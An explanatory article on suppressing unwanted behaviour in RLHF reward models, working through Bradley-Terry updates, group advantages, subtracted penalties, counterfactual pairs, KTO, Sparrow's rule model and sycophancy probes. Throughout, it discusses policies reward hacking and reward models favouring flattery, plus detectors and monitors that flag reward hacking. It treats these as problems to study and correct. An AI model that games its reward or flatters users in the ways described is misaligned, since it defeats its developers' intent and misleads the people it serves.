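# Using negative feedback to suppress unwanted behaviour in learned reward models

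## What is a learned reward model, and what counts as negative feedback?

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, such as a chatbot's reply to a question or a few seconds of movement by a simulated robot. The score is the training signal for a second system, the policy, which writes the replies or chooses the movements. Developers build reward models for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving helpful answers. Most people can still read two answers and pick the better one.

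Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, separate learning what the policy should achieve from learning how to achieve it. A reward model trained on a user's feedback defines the goal, and the policy learns to reach it through reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Their case relies partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through ChatGPT, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of several stages in training current language models.

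A learned reward model is a function fitted to examples, so it will be wrong somewhere. If it gives high scores to flattering replies, the policy will drift towards flattery, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly. Developers can respond with negative feedback, meaning any signal that a behaviour should score lower. But the reward model uses the same weights to score flattering replies and kind ones, so a signal aimed at flattery may lower both scores, or it may lower only the score of the exact phrasing that developers labelled.

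### Fitting scores to comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. In an example prompt from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warm reply calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests one quick run-through. Suppose there is also a flattering reply, not in the book, which assures the user that anyone so gifted will give a dazzling talk. A labeller who compares the warm and flattering replies and picks the warm one produces one preference pair.

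To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance of choosing one response over another depend on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

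loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3 points, 0.69 when the two responses tie, and 3.05 when the preferred response trails by 3. The network is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. Lambert notes that developers commonly train it on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

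*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only differences in that number count, and individual annotators' quirks have no effect. Real preference data often break these assumptions. The single number causes the most trouble for negative feedback, because a reply that is kind, useful and a little fawning gets one score, which doesn't separate credit for kindness from credit for fawning.

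### Training the policy on the scores

In a common recipe, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Among the variants Lambert describes, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also divides by the group's standard deviation, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) replaces the group average with a separate network's prediction. Methods without such a network apply the same advantage to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in the response, so a fawning sentence and the sound advice around it become more or less likely together.

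Most RLHF recipes also hold the policy near its starting point. From the reward of each response y to a prompt x they subtract

β × (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the current policy, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the pull. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the bracket is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced a way of training a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, explain why the KL term matters. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text in its training data, and without the term the policy may lose its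 variety and collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The KL term penalises distance from the reference model, whatever behaviour caused it, so it cannot replace a specific penalty on flattery. According to Lambert, many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning models now turn the term off entirely.

### Why a score of minus 3 is not a penalty

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the nervous speaker, and the reward model gives them the invented scores in the second column below.

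| Reply | Score | Advantage | Score plus 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | −3 | +2 | 7 | +2 |
| Warm | −4 | +1 | 6 | +1 |
| Blunt | −5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Off-topic | −8 | −3 | 2 | −3 |

Although every score is negative, training makes the flattering reply more likely, because −3 is the best score in a group that averages −5. Adding 10 to all four scores doesn't change any advantage. It doesn't change any preference probability either, because the constant cancels in r(A) − r(B). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves this for a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore determine only the relative scores of replies to the same prompt, and give no basis for comparing the score of a reply about presentations with that of a reply about tax.

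Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions also have the same optimal policy, under the objective with the KL term, if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β). Adding a constant to every score multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels because the probabilities must sum to one. But lowering only one response's score by δ divides the odds of that response against any other by e^(δ/β). With β at 0.5, a cut of 1 point divides those odds by about seven.

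A penalty is a change in the gaps between scores, and the zero point is a convention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), for example, recentres each reward model so that the initial policy scores 0 on average. With that choice, a negative score means "worse than the initial policy's average". The spread of the scores, however, directly affects training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that improvement can be slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, wherever those scores sit on the scale.

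If all four replies flatter the user and each loses 2 points for it, the group average also falls by 2 and the advantages don't change. However, in control tasks that add up rewards over time steps, adding a constant to every reward can change behaviour if the policy influences episode length, because an extra point per step adds more to a long episode than to a short one.

### How unwanted behaviour earns a high score

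Labellers' choices contain patterns that nobody intended, and a reward model can exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of the data behind several open reward models. Where only one response in a pair used list formatting, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then built pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, people slightly disfavoured responses with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models favoured them (+0.36). Flattery was partly an exception, since the reward models picked flattering replies about as often as people did, which suggests that some unwanted behaviour scores well because raters like it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence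 that reward models typically rely on several such cues at once, each of which carries some real information about quality. This makes correction difficult, because a longer answer is sometimes better and suppressing length in every case can remove useful content.

A policy that exploits such a cue is reward hacking, which means raising the reward score without doing what the developers meant the reward to encourage. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Penalties can make a reward model harder to exploit, but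 a patched model that still differs from the true reward therefore remains exploitable in principle.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical threshold, counting it as hacking when the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. In its traffic example, a reward for average speed leads autonomous cars to block a highway on-ramp. The average rises because traffic on the highway moves freely, but the cars on the ramp stop completely.

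### The forms that negative feedback takes

Leike and colleagues list many ways users have communicated their intentions to a learning system, including demonstrations, numerical scores, feedback on single actions, and preferences between trajectories (recorded sequences of behaviour). Negative feedback is just as varied, and every form leaves some details for the developer to decide.

A preference pair records that one response to a prompt is worse than another, but not how much worse or which difference between them was the reason. If the rejected response was flattering, long and wrong, the reward model can reduce its loss by penalising any of those features. Some developers add information about how much worse the rejected response is. Lambert describes how the loss for Llama 2's reward model included a margin taken from annotators' ratings. The choice of rejected responses also matters.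 *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if they are all obviously bad, the data may teach coarse refusal or a preference for certain formats, but not subtle truthfulness.

A thumbs-down doesn't come with a better reply to the same prompt, so the developer has to decide what the bad reply should score lower than. It also doesn't show what the user disliked, which could be the flattery, the advice or the wait. Lambert mentions weaker signals of the same kind, such as regenerating an answer or closing the tab.

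A rule-violation verdict makes the reason for the negative feedback explicit. A person or another model checks the reply against a written rule, for example that the assistant must not praise users without grounds, and returns a pass or a fail. The verdict doesn't show how serious a violation was. It also doesn't show how good a passing reply is, since an empty reply passes too.

A subtracted penalty turns a verdict of this kind into a number:

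adjusted reward = r(x,y) − λ × d(x,y)

where d(x,y) is 1 if a detector finds the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and λ, the penalty weight, sets the cost. The reward model's own weights stay as they were. The formula supplies no value for λ, and every mistake of the detector passes straight into the reward. (A constraint, which caps how often the behaviour may occur, is an alternative to naming a price.)

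Two further forms of negative feedback are used mainly in control tasks. A failed demonstration is a recorded attempt that ended badly, such as a robot arm reaching for a cup and knocking it over. The label covers the whole recording, although most of the movements may have been fine. Leike and colleagues use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of working out which movements caused the failure. A flagged state marks a single moment, such as when the arm touches the cup from the side. It doesn't specify how far around that state the low score should reach, or whether the state is bad in itself or only because of what usually comes next.

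### Three tests for a penalty

Researchers have faced much the same gaps in model editing, which changes individual facts in a trained language model. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) judge an edit by three measures. Reliability is accuracy on the edited case. Generalisation is accuracy on equivalent cases, such as rephrasings of the same question. Locality is the share of unrelated cases on which the edit leaves the output unchanged.

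Reliability, generality and locality also apply to penalties. Suppose developers want to stop flattery but keep warmth, and they penalise the reply about the dazzling talk. The penalty is reliable if that reply now scores lower relative to the warm and blunt ones. It generalises if other flattery, such as praise for a mediocre poem or eager agreement with a mistaken opinion, also scores lower relative to the alternatives. It is local if the warm reply keeps its lead over the blunt one and earned praise for a good poem scores as it did before. All of these checks should compare scores between replies to the same prompt, because lowering every reply's score by 2 points leaves the differences unchanged.

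Locality needs a harder test here than in model editing, where Yao and colleagues check inputs unrelated to the edit. A penalty on flattery puts warmth most at risk, because the two are closely related and share reassurance and positive words.

Success on one or even two of these measures is weak evidence of success on the rest. Yao and colleagues tested several editing methods on GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, using a standard set of facts to rewrite. Ordinary fine-tuning of selected layers scored 99.90% on reliability and 97.53% on generalisation but 1.02% on locality, because the edits also changed nearly every unrelated answer. A method named Knowledge Editor scored 94.38% on locality but 13.40% on reliability, so it preserved most other answers but failed at most of the edits. Another, MEMIT, scored 99.90% on reliability and 97.17% on locality but missed about a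 quarter of the rephrasings. These results come from editing facts and can't be used to estimate the size of the same effects in reward models.

A penalty can also lower a score too far, which the editing tests do not cover because an edited fact is either right or wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which GPT-4o had rewritten the rejected response to exaggerate an unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average across the five features, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attributed this rise to overcorrection, since the models had picked flattering replies slightly less often than people did even before the fine-tuning. Average scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, barely changed, so a check of overall quality would have missed the problem.

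## How does one rejected answer change what a reward model scores?

One rejected answer can lower the scores of many others, including some that labellers would have liked. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear reward model, which describes each answer by a list of features and scores it as a weighted sum:

r(y) = w · φ(y)

Here φ(y) is the list of feature values for answer y, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Large reward models also end in a linear layer, so much of what follows applies to them too.

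### The update from one preference pair

Let d be the preferred answer's lead, which in a linear model is w · (φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)). The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is −log σ(d). The derivative of log σ(d) with respect to d is 1 − σ(d), which equals σ(−d), and the derivative of d with respect to the weights is the feature difference. Multiplying the two gives

gradient of the loss = −σ(−d) × (φ(preferred) − φ(rejected))

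Training moves the weights against the gradient, so with step size η

new w = w + η × σ(−d) × (φ(preferred) − φ(rejected))

The feature difference sets the direction in which the weights move. The factor σ(−d) is the probability the model assigned to the wrong choice, so it measures how wrong the model was. If both answers have a feature to the same degree, it cancels in the subtraction and its weight doesn't change.

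### Rejecting the same flattering reply in two different pairs

Suppose the features are flattery, warmth and accuracy, each either 0 or 1, and every weight starts at 0.5. A labeller rejects a flattering, warm but inaccurate reply, (1, 1, 0), in favour of a curt but accurate one, (0, 0, 1). With the starting weights, the rejected reply scores 1.0 and the preferred reply 0.5, so d is −0.5 and σ(−d) is about 0.62. The feature difference is (−1, −1, 1), so a step size of 1 moves the weights to about (−0.12, −0.12, 1.12).

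The weight on warmth has fallen as much as the weight on flattery, although the labeller may not have objected to warmth. If the labeller instead rejects the same reply in favour of one that is only warm, (0, 1, 0), the error factor is again 0.62, but the feature difference is (−1, 0, 0). The weights become (−0.12, 0.5, 0.5), so only the weight on flattery has fallen.

| Reply | Score before | After losing to the accurate reply | After losing to the warm reply |
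|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering and warm | 1.00 | −0.24 | 0.38 |
| Warm | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.50 |
| Accurate | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| Warm and accurate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flattering and accurate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

After the comparison with the accurate reply, a warm reply scores below 0, which is the score of a reply with none of the three features. Warmth now lowers the score of accurate replies too. A flattering and accurate reply still scores 1.00, and its lead over the plain warm reply has grown from 0.5 to 1.12. This one label has therefore penalised warmth, a neighbouring behaviour, and failed to suppress some of the flattery it targeted.

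More training on the same pair won't separate the weights on flattery and warmth, because every further step runs along the same line, (−1, −1, 1), and changes both equally. Separating them takes a different pair. If a labeller now prefers a warm and accurate reply to a merely accurate one, a single step raises the weight on warmth to about 0.41 and leaves the other two weights unchanged.

If the two answers in a pair differ in only one feature, the rejection counts only against that feature. Ordinary pairs together can also separate the effect of flattery from that of warmth if the two often appear apart in the data, but in real conversations they usually appear together.

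### Lowering one answer or raising the other

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall because the rejected answer lost points, because the preferred answer gained some, or because both moved in the same direction by different amounts. In the comparison with the accurate reply, the flattering reply lost 1.24 points and the accurate one gained 0.62. In the comparison with the warm reply, the flattering reply lost 0.62 points and the warm one's score didn't change.

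For a choice between those two replies, only the gap matters. But a policy chooses among many replies, and the other ones feel the difference. Points that the accurate reply gains also go to every other accurate reply, flattering ones included, which is how the flattering and accurate reply in the table escaped. A developer who meant "flattery is bad" may have taught mostly "accuracy is good", and the training loss looks equally healthy either way. (Some methods for local repair add a term to the loss that settles which of the two scores has to move.)

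### When a neural network learns the features

In a neural network nobody labels the features. The network computes its own for each answer, a long list of numbers called a hidden representation and written h(y). Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training pair changes the score of any other answer y when only that final layer learns:

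change in r(y) = η × σ(−d) × h(y) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

An answer's score rises if its representation is more aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's, and falls if the reverse holds. The answer's exact wording affects this change only through its representation.

Overlap between features weakens the protection that a single-feature pair gives, because two texts that differ in one feature to a reader may differ in more than one in the network's representation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network represents flattery and warmth as two directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.6. The rejected reply contains both, and the preferred reply contains only warmth. The difference between them is the flattery direction, which overlaps with warmth, so with the error factor of 0.62 the preferred reply's score falls by about 0.37. The rejected reply's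 score falls by about 1.0, so the loss improves even though the preferred reply scores lower than before.

The formula assumes fixed representations. If the whole network learns, extra terms appear that depend on its architecture, and Razin and colleagues describe these as hard to interpret. The network may or may not learn to distinguish flattery from warmth. The researchers' experiments trained all the parameters, however, and the results matched the simplified formula's predictions. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies expressing agreement, which were always preferred, and four expressing disagreement, which were always rejected. Reward models with a separate scoring layer then ranked paraphrases of these replies perfectly. Reward models that derive the score from the policy's own word probabilities got about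 2% right, because an update that raises one reply's score can lower the score of a reply that says the same thing in different words.

Perfect transfer on agreement and disagreement is encouraging, but the two are very easy to tell apart, and in a general chat setting models with a scoring layer also became less accurate on paraphrased replies. The experiment did not test whether scores for a neighbouring behaviour, such as warmth, stayed the same when they should have. A penalty spreads to new wordings of the target because their representations are similar, and it would spread to warmth for the same reason.

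Pairs that isolate one feature also produce weak updates. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that the size of the Bradley-Terry gradient depends on the prediction error σ(−d) and the distance between the two hidden representations. This relation is exact for the final layer; for the rest of the network it is an upper bound that assumes the representations vary smoothly. When they grouped pairs with almost the same prediction error, gradients still grew with distance. The same pattern appears in the flattery example, where both comparisons had an error factor of 0.62, but the preferred reply's lead grew by 1.87 points against the accurate reply and by only 0.62 against the warm one.

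Their remedy, NormBT, weights each pair by the inverse of its distance, relative to a running average. They trained two small base models (of two and three billion parameters) on two datasets each and tested them on RewardBench. Accuracy on reasoning pairs, where a single error often separates the two answers, rose in all four settings, by between 3 and 8 percentage points. In the setting with the largest gain, from 67.05% to 74.60%, accuracy on chat fell from 86.03% to 83.80% and on safety from 89.86% to 88.78%. None of these categories tests flattery separately, so a benefit for penalties is plausible but untested. The reweighting also risks amplifying arbitrary labels, since some pairs are close because the two answers are about equally good.

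### Building pairs that differ in one feature

Pairs of answers that differ in one feature are rare in ordinary data, so researchers have language models write them. Each of these counterfactual pairs consists of an answer and a version of it with one feature changed.

Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose extra training pairs reduced most biases but overcorrected flattery, measured those biases using pairs of rewritten answers. A language model leaves traces of its style in any text it rewrites, so they rewrote each answer to exaggerate the unwanted feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. Both members of the pair therefore carried the same traces. Fine-tuning on pairs with the exaggerated version marked as rejected reduced the average gap between how often reward models and people chose such versions, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

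Even so, the pairs don't isolate flattery perfectly. In one printed example about exercise, the plain reply says in nine words that research shows multiple benefits. The flattering reply is more than twice as long, calls the topic "truly amazing" and doesn't mention research. A reward model trained on this pair can lower its weight on flattery, enthusiasm or length, or raise its weight on citing evidence.

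*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that doesn't need a list of unwanted features. A language model lists the properties that should determine quality for a given question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The better version becomes the preferred answer. This gives the reward model many training pairs that differ mainly in one of these properties.

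Some other things do change, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs. It takes two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither is of any use there, so whatever gap remains in their scores must come from length, format or tone. For a tied pair with score gap Δ, the loss is

tie loss = −½ × (log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ))

which is lowest when the gap is zero.

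With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base model and a Bradley-Terry reward model, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench to 85.46%, from 79.14% with ordinary training. An earlier augmentation method, RRM, reached 83.46%. Most of Crome's lead came from the safety category, where it scored 84.05% against RRM's 73.13%. On Chat-Hard, which contains the trickier conversational pairs, Crome scored 65.83%, below RRM's 69.15%. In a variant that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one, Crome outperformed the alternatives on 21 of 23 types of text change that preserve meaning. The neutral pairs contributed to this, since every version of Crome that included them did better than one trained only on the quality rewrites.

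Crome protects only the properties on the language model's list, so someone using it to suppress flattery could lose warmth as well. If warmth isn't on the list, no quality pair shows that it matters, and the neutral pairs treat it like any other matter of tone. A network could learn that warmth counts only in a relevant reply, but it could equally learn that warmth never counts. Adding warmth to the list is safer, but it requires some of the foresight that Crome was designed to do without.

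### Feedback without a preferred answer

A thumbs-down applies to a single reply, so there is no second reply whose shared features could cancel out. In the linear model, a training step that simply lowers the score of the flattering and warm reply moves the weights along (−1, −1, 0), so each such step reduces the weight on warmth as well as the weight on flattery. Only other feedback, such as a thumbs-up for a warm reply without flattery, can correct this.

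Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is the best-known way of training on unpaired verdicts. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *KTO*, borrowing from prospect theory the idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO trains the policy directly. Its implicit reward r for a reply is the logarithm of the reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models. Leaving out a constant that weights bad replies against good ones, the loss for a reply with a thumbs-down is

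loss = σ(β × (r − z))

so training pushes the reply below the reference point. That settles the question of which score should move, at least for the reply itself.

KTO also treats large errors differently from the Bradley-Terry loss. With β set to 1, a bad reply exactly at the reference point gets a push of 0.25, but one 5 points above it gets less than 0.01, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. In a preference pair where the rejected reply leads by 5 points, the Bradley-Terry factor is 0.99. KTO is therefore less sensitive to mislabelled replies, but it also nearly ignores a bad reply that the policy strongly favours, which may be the habit that most needs correcting. In the researchers' experiments, KTO matched or beat preference-based training on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. These experiments compared overall quality and did not measure effects on neighbouring behaviours.

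In control tasks, the counterpart of a thumbs-down is a failed demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded behaviour, normally using only successful attempts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) introduced a method that also uses failed ones. It looks for a reward whose policy matches the average features of the successful attempts and differs from those of the failed ones. For example, if a robot arm extends smoothly towards a cup in every attempt but knocks it over in some, the policy still has to match the smooth extension, and the collision distinguishes the failures from the successes. On simulated and real-robot data, the method learned faster and generalised better than a standard method that used only successes, especially when successes were scarce.

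### What people mean by a punishment

All these methods treat negative feedback as a measurement of how good a behaviour is, but experiments suggest that human teachers often use it differently. *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examined whether teachers give rewards and punishments as quantities for the learner to maximise, or as signals from which they expect the learner to work out what they want. People leaned strongly towards signalling. For example, they would reward each correct step so freely that a learner who only added up rewards could do best by going in a loop and collecting them again.

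MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that feedback on an action also depends on how the learner has been behaving. A trainer can approve of an action when it improves on the learner's usual behaviour and disapprove of the same action when it falls short. They modelled this feedback as the action's advantage over the current policy's average behaviour.

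Suppose a chatbot flatters users in every sentence. Users welcome a reply with only one compliment and approve it. Months later, after training has removed most of the flattery, they give the same reply a thumbs-down. A reward model that pools the two periods must give the reply a single score and will treat the disagreement as noise. Preference pairs reduce this problem because the labeller compares two replies side by side, although what people have come to expect may still influence the choice. However, pairs don't convey the labeller's purpose. Someone who rejects a reply that is both flattering and warm may mean "stop buttering me up", and a human learner would probably understand, but the gradient contains only the difference between the two replies' features.

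### Reversing the training examples behind a bad reply

A thumbs-down can also help identify the training data that led to a bad reply. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use complaints about replies to find the preference pairs responsible, then train the reward model on those pairs in reverse.

The search relies on the update rule above, in which each pair pushes the weights along its feature difference. A reply therefore gets a high score if its features resemble the differences in some of the training pairs. For every bad reply, the method collects the nearest pairs until a weighted average of their feature differences reproduces the reply's features, or comes as close as the data allow. One bad reply in the paper recommends soft leggings and a cropped sweater for a job interview. The search led to a pair in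 which someone had asked for comfortable casual trousers and the labeller had preferred the answer that suggested leggings. That label was sensible for the original question and did harm only when it affected how the model scored replies about interviews.

Gradient steps then make the recorded choices in these pairs less probable. In the flattery example, this means subtracting the feature difference instead of adding it. One reversed step undoes only about a third of the original update, because the preferred reply now leads by 1.37 points and the error factor has fallen to 0.20. The steps get larger as the lead shrinks, and they don't stop at the original weights. The number of steps therefore determines whether the reward model only forgets the recorded preference or goes on to learn the opposite one, which acts as a new penalty.

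The pair about trousers was useful for other questions, so reversing it can make the answers to those questions worse. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second phase, in which they fine-tune the policy on the altered reward model only for the prompts with bad replies. For the remaining prompts, they use a KL term to keep the policy close to the original.

The experiments covered dialogue and summarisation, using models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The original policy answered 500 reserved prompts, and a separate reward model, with a threshold set by human judgement, classified 24% to 29% of the replies as bad. The search traced the bad replies to a little over 2% of the preference pairs used to train the reward model. When trained with PPO, the smallest model's win rate against its pre-RLHF version rose from 68.0% to 78.5% on unseen dialogue prompts, with GPT-4 as judge.

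The second phase was essential. The table shows how often the corrected policy beat the original on held-out prompts, across all models, tasks, algorithms and judges.

| | Prompts with bad replies | All reserved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the KL term | 68.6% to 81.3% | 62.4% to 78.6% |
| Without the KL term | 82.8% to 92.4% | 32.0% to 50.8% |

Without the KL term, the target replies improved even more, but the policy as a whole got worse in 15 of 16 comparisons. Good replies were damaged more than the overall figures show. For the smallest model, trained with PPO and judged by GPT-4, 29.4% of the prompts had bad replies. The corrected policy won 84.1% of the comparisons on those prompts and 39.2% overall, so it won only about 20% on prompts that the original policy had answered well. With the KL term, the same calculation gives about 67%, so the good replies seem to have improved too.

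These results have two weaknesses. The reward model that marked replies as bad was also one of the two judges, although GPT-4 broadly agreed with it. More importantly, Liu and colleagues compare the result only with the policy before any extra training. Without a policy given the same additional fine-tuning on the unaltered reward model, they can't show how much of the gain comes from reversing the pairs. The contrast with and without the KL term doesn't have this problem, and it is more useful to anyone planning a penalty. In these experiments, the policy's training protected other replies, since nothing in the reversed gradient itself confined the change to the replies people had complained about. Developers can also leave the old pairs alone and add new ones, as Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* when they retrain a reward model on corrected examples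 of its own faults.

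## What happens when a penalty is subtracted from the reward model's score?

Developers can also leave the reward model's weights unchanged and subtract a penalty from its score, which gives r(x,y) − λ × d(x,y). The detector's output, d, can be a yes-or-no verdict, a probability or an unbounded score. A warm reply that the detector passes keeps its original score, whereas training the reward model on a rejected flattering reply could lower that score because the model represents warmth and flattery in similar ways. Subtracting a penalty can still have side effects if the detector flags acceptable replies, or if the policy, which writes flattering and warm replies with the same weights, learns more from the penalty than its developers intended.

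### Four replies with the same score

Suppose the policy writes four replies to a prompt and the reward model gives each a score of 1. All four advantages are then 0. If a judge flags one reply and λ is 0.5, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.875. The flagged reply now has an advantage of −0.375, and the other three have +0.125 each. If the judge flags all four, the update changes nothing, because subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the advantages at 0.

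| Flagged replies | Advantage of each flagged reply | Advantage of each unflagged reply | Total push against the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.375 | +0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.125 | +0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0 | none left | 0 |

Penalties lose much of their force once nearly all replies show the behaviour. In a group where a share p of the replies show it, the total push is proportional to p × (1 − p), which peaks when half of them do. When 95% of all replies show the behaviour, every reply shows it in about 81% of groups of four, and those groups contain no signal against it.

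Each unflagged reply gains 0.125 regardless of its quality. If one has a fault that no detector covers, training reinforces that fault, which is one way a new bad habit can replace an old one.

Replies rarely tie, so a penalty also has to exceed any lead the unwanted reply has over the others. In the earlier example of the nervous speaker, the flattering reply scored −3 and the other three scored −4, −5 and −8. A penalty of 2 points lowers the flattering reply's score to −5, but the group average is then −5.5, so training still makes flattery more likely. The flattering reply's advantage turns negative only when λ exceeds 2.67, its original lead over the average of the other three.

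Some algorithms, including GRPO in its original form, divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so λ matters only relative to the other differences in reward. In the tied group with one flagged reply, the penalty is the only source of variation, so the flagged reply's advantage is −1.73 and the others' is +0.58 whether λ is 0.5 or 0.005.

When a detector wrongly flags an honest response, the penalty lowers that response's score too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes judges that score each response from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking. For each judge and environment, the researchers set a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest responses in a validation set. At that rate, a group of 16 honest responses has a 56% chance of containing at least one false alarm. If false alarms are random, they mostly add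 noise, because every kind of honest response loses the same amount on average. If they fall mainly on responses that share a feature, such as warmth, the policy learns to avoid that feature.

### Rule violations in Sparrow

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) introduced Sparrow, an early chatbot trained with detectors of this kind. Its developers replaced a general demand for good behaviour with 23 written rules, such as not claiming to have a body and not giving medical advice. They asked people to talk Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, collected 14,576 such dialogues, and used ratings of them to train a rule model. Given a dialogue and the text of a rule, this model estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule.

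For reinforcement learning, the developers added the average rule score to the score of an ordinary preference model, then subtracted a small penalty per token and a large one for badly formatted replies. Each rule score was the probability that Sparrow had followed that rule, so rewarding compliance amounted to penalising violations. The two models' outputs had different ranges, so the developers rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation before adding them, which served the same purpose as λ.

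Averaging over rules means a single violation lowers the score only slightly. With 20 rules, a reply that almost certainly breaks one (a score of 0.01) and follows the rest perfectly has an average score of 0.95 before rescaling. When Sparrow chose among several finished replies, its developers used a geometric mean, which gives the same reply 0.79.

Training on the preference model alone made people like the replies much more, but it also raised the rate of rule violations. Adding the rule scores lowered that rate, as did training on more adversarial questions. Doing both gave the lowest rate, and people still clearly preferred the replies to those of the prompted baseline model. Violations didn't fall for some rules, including those on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The developers suggested several reasons, including that they had collected less data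 on these rules to protect the raters' wellbeing. For example, the rule on microaggressions had 515 ratings, while the rule on claiming feelings had 4,302.

The Sparrow experiments show that preference scores and rule scores can conflict, and that a combined reward can improve on the baseline for both. They measured general preference but did not check whether a rule also suppressed acceptable responses similar to those it prohibits. The rule on medical advice would have made a good test, because it explicitly allows general discussion of biology and medicine.

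### A sycophancy probe inside the reward model

The rule model needed thousands of labelled dialogues, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used about 400 examples to build a sycophancy detector that reads the reward model's internal activations. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear, such as praising a poem because the user likes it. A reward model may represent this behaviour internally and still reward it. In that case, a simple classifier can detect the behaviour from the activations, and a penalty can lower the score accordingly.

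Their classifier, called a linear probe, averages the activations at one layer over the words of a reply and computes a weighted sum of the result. The sum is positive for sycophantic replies and negative for candid ones, so subtracting λ times the sum also gives candid replies a bonus. At the layer they chose, the probe classified 94% of its test examples correctly. It also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on a set of political questions that were not in its training data.

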